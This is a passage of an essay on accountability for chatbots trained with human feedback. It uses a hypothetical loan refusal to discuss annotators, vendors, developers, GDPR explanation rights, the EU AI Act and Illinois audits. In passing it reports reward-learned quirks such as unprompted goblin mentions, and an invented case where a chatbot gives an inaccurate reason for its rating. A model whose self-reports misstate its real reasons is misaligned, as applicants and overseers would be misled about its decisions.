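Written principles may also concentrate influence among fewer people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. OpenAI says that dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, that anyone at the company can propose changes, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. The annotators on large labelling platforms don't represent humanity as a whole, but they far outnumber these authors and don't all work for the company whose model they are judging.

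The comparison with annotators is less damaging to written principles than it looks, because developers already shaped annotators' choices through hiring and instructions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Publishing a rulebook makes this influence visible. But a rulebook also replaces many small judgements with a few large ones, so an author's blind spot can affect every conversation the rule covers. Listing Claude models as contributors doesn't obviously broaden the group of authors, since Anthropic had trained them on its earlier principles.

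Publishing the principles lets outsiders spot and challenge changes to them. In its October revision, OpenAI dropped a section telling its models to love humanity and described the cuts as removing style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the two versions, found the deletion and objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Nobody could have made that objection to a change in the annotators' unwritten habits, but OpenAI remains free to ignore it.

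## What can outsiders check, and who has to answer?

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a person or body that can question the explanation, judge the conduct and impose consequences, as a court can with a bank. A blogger who objects to OpenAI's rules has no power over the company, so OpenAI can ignore the objection.

A company can explain its model's behaviour well without being accountable for it. OpenAI traced its model's mentions of goblins to a reward, but no outsider had demanded the training records. A court might also hold a company accountable by awarding damages for a harmful answer, even if nobody ever learns what in training produced it.

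### Four parties and one refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to rate loan applications. The chatbot gives an applicant, Ana, a low rating, and a loan officer refuses her a loan partly because of it. At least four parties contributed to that rating.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Which response won each comparison | Why they chose it, if someone asked them at the time |
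| Data vendor | Who the annotators were, and how it paid and checked them | Whose judgements the labels contain |
| Developer | The instructions, the base model, the training settings and the release | What the training was meant to reward, and what tests found |
| Bank | The prompt, Ana's data and the weight given to the rating | Why it used a chatbot, and how the rating affected the decision |

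The annotators are the least responsible because they followed instructions, probably never saw a loan application, and couldn't have known that a bank would use the model this way.

Vendors have more control, because they recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert says the vendor and developer agree on long, detailed instructions before the work starts. In an example contract worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers labels in batches over several weeks, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early ones because of quality problems. An auditor would therefore need to know which labels the developer kept, which it discarded, and why. A vendor's own account may not be enough, because Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they owed only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked with.

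Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say that whoever builds an application with RLHF should specify the ethics they used and answer questions about whose preferences count. This works when the model's developer also runs the chatbot, but it works badly for the bank, which didn't choose the annotators and has none of the records. It is fairer for each party to answer for what it controlled, which leaves the developer mostly responsible for the feedback.

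### What outsiders can inspect

The same 2023 paper contains an early complaint that reward models receive too little scrutiny. Researchers and the public were testing finished chatbots intensively, but developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a closed chatbot by sending it prompts, but they can't test a private reward model this way, even though the company may reuse it to train the next chatbot. Developers usually judged a reward model by whether it produced a good chatbot, which doesn't show what values the reward model favours.

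This complaint is now partly out of date. Christian and colleagues, for example, could score every one-word answer with ten open reward models. But the complaint still applies to the reward models behind most commercial chatbots, and other material is also only partly available.

| Material | What outsiders can get | What they usually can't get |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment | The human choices behind commercial models |
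| Annotator instructions | Older examples, such as OpenAI's for InstructGPT | The instructions in use now |
| Reward models | Open ones, mostly from universities and small developers | Those of the biggest companies |
| Weights | Open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Closed models such as Claude |
| System cards, which describe a model and its safety tests | Results and summaries | Enough detail to repeat many of the tests |

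Many preference datasets are public, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preferences are two HelpSteer datasets from Nvidia. OLMo 2's preference pairs are public, but GPT-4o labelled them. One obstacle is that vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. Many new teams use feedback from AI models instead of human data.

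### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information a company might disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

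The fall in the average overstates the decline in openness. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's research centre CRFM, explains that the team changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and all four lowered the average. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%.

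Three of the indicators directly concern human feedback. They cover where a company gets new human-made data, what instructions it gives the people who produce it, and how it pays and protects them. Another covers the objective at each stage of training. No indicator is specifically about reward models, so a company could probably get full marks without letting anyone test the one it uses. The Index also measures whether a company discloses its practices, not whether they are good, so a developer could earn the point for annotator instructions by publishing bad ones.

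A company can release a model's weights without being open about the feedback used to train it. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Researchers can examine the internal state of Meta's Llama models but can't read most of the human choices that shaped them.

### The right to an explanation

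European data protection law gives some people a right to reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Article 15 entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court hearing the case, the information she received suggested she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment.

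The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. It could be acceptable to tell the customer how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

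This comes close to requiring an auditable reason. The customer must be able to understand the explanation, and an account of what would have changed the result identifies what made a difference. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason the company invents afterwards, so a chatbot's self-report would not be enough unless somebody had tested it.

The customer may still have to rely on someone else to check the explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. National law can't impose a general rule that trade secrets always take priority.

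### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU's AI Act, different people get different information. The Act also applies to developers outside the EU that put general-purpose models on the EU market (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| What the Act requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| The AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (Article 86) | The person affected, from the organisation using the system |
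| How the developer trained the model, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for (Article 53 and Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| The model's capabilities and limits, and the type and origin of its training data (Article 53 and Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| A summary of the training content (Article 53) | The public |

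Annex XI is the part of the EU AI Act most relevant to human feedback. It requires developers to document what a model is optimised for and how they obtained, selected and curated its training data, which on a natural reading includes preference pairs. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, developers must also document alignment and fine-tuning where applicable. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties unless the model poses such a risk.

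A developer could meet these requirements and still leave the reasons for a behaviour unknown. "The model maximises a reward learned from human preferences" would accurately describe the optimisation target without revealing that the reward favours goblins or short answers. The Annex covers the developer's intentions and methods, but the studies of reward models and training data show that models also learn things nobody intended. The European Commission can investigate further by requesting more information and running its own evaluations. But Annex XII doesn't require the developer to tell a company like the bank what the model is designed to optimise for.

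The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act. The most important change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), affects stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those intended to assess people's creditworthiness. Their obligations moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delays to technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance running late.

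The delay makes Article 86 harder to rely on. The article is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk obligations, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. A lawyer could argue that it already applies, or that it has little practical effect until those obligations apply. Ana would be unwise to depend on it before December 2027.

### An audit law for catastrophes

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models.

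The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the Act's rules on these plans. Auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need, and their pay can't depend on their findings. Developers must publish the audit report, with redactions where necessary.

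These audits won't generally cover training feedback. A catastrophic risk under the Act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. The audit rules don't mention preference data, annotators or reward models. The Act's definition of a frontier model mentions reinforcement learning because the computing power used for it counts towards the threshold.

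An auditor might examine some feedback indirectly. If a developer's plan relies on preference training to make a model refuse to help with weapons, the auditor could ask for evidence that the training works. Flattery, needless lectures and unfair loan ratings would still fall outside the audit. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so someone in Ana's position couldn't sue under it.

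The Act's rules on access could still help with auditing feedback. They let a developer require that auditors review sensitive material on the developer's premises and not copy it. Similar rules would let an auditor read annotators' instructions and a sample of their choices without making them public, although a vendor's contract might need to allow it.

### What the bank owes Ana

Ana's rights under the GDPR depend on how the loan officer used the rating. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), where the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. If the officer nearly always refuses people with low ratings, Ana has a good argument that she is entitled to an explanation of hers. The bank would owe her the explanation if it ran the chatbot,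 but if a credit agency had used the chatbot and sold the rating to the bank, the agency would owe it, as Dun & Bradstreet did.

If the officer treated the rating as one consideration among several, the GDPR's right to information about the logic might not apply. Article 86 was designed to cover more cases, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It would require the bank to explain the chatbot's role and the main elements of the decision. Either way, Ana can ask for the personal data the bank holds about her, including the rating.

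A useful explanation would come from rerunning her application with one detail changed at a time. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently, so the bank would have to run each version repeatedly. These results are invented:

| Version of Ana's application | Low ratings in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 84 |
| Income 20% higher | 81 |
| No four-month gap in employment | 22 |

Suppose the chatbot had written that Ana's income was too low. The test suggests that this is wrong and that the employment gap mattered much more. If the bank repeated the chatbot's explanation, Ana might waste her appeal on proving her income. If the bank told her about the gap, she could reply that she had been on parental leave. The bank would then have to defend counting the leave against her or change its decision.

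The bank can do all this without access to the preference data, but it must keep the prompt and settings and be able to run the same version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the bank may be unable to reconstruct the decision.

Ana might also want to know why the chatbot penalises employment gaps at all. The bank can check whether its own prompt is responsible. If it isn't, the cause could be the model's original training text, annotators' choices or the instructions they followed, and only the developer has the records to find out. None of the rules described here entitles Ana to that answer from the developer. A regulator could ask for the documentation, but is unlikely to do so over a single refused loan.

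### Is testing outcomes enough?

One view is that a model's reasons don't need to be auditable if its results are good. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. A regulator could give a lending model thousands of test applications, check whether it treats comparable people alike, and see whether the borrowers it rates highly repay their loans. Such tests don't depend on the developer being honest about how it trained the model, and they can reveal discrimination that a persuasive explanation would hide.

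This is a strong argument for requiring outcome tests, but it does little to justify relying on them alone. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a serious error, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000. A million applications could still produce as many as 1,000 serious errors. The test result also covers only applications like the ones tested, and it no longer holds once the developer updates the model.

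A verified reason can help with cases that nobody has tested. If the bank knows that the model penalises employment gaps, it can expect trouble for applicants who were ill, caring for a relative or in prison, and test those cases next. Without the reason, it would have to think of each group separately. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues argue that a reward model's high rate of agreement with annotators can hide conflicts between the people whose choices went into the data, so they recommend controlled examples that test what the model distinguishes.

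Good average results also don't help someone who thinks the system misread their application. If the model is right about 99% of borrowers, Ana could still be in the other 1%, and she can't show this without knowing what counted against her. A defender of outcome testing could suggest that the bank have a person reconsider every disputed refusal, which would correct some mistakes, but the reviewer would also need to know which details had affected the rating, or might give too much weight to the same misleading one.

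The employment-gap test shows what affected Ana's rating, but the gap might matter much less for an applicant with a larger deposit. A bank could also report only a test that makes its decision look reasonable. Regulators could reduce this risk by choosing some of the tests themselves and requiring the bank to report every result.
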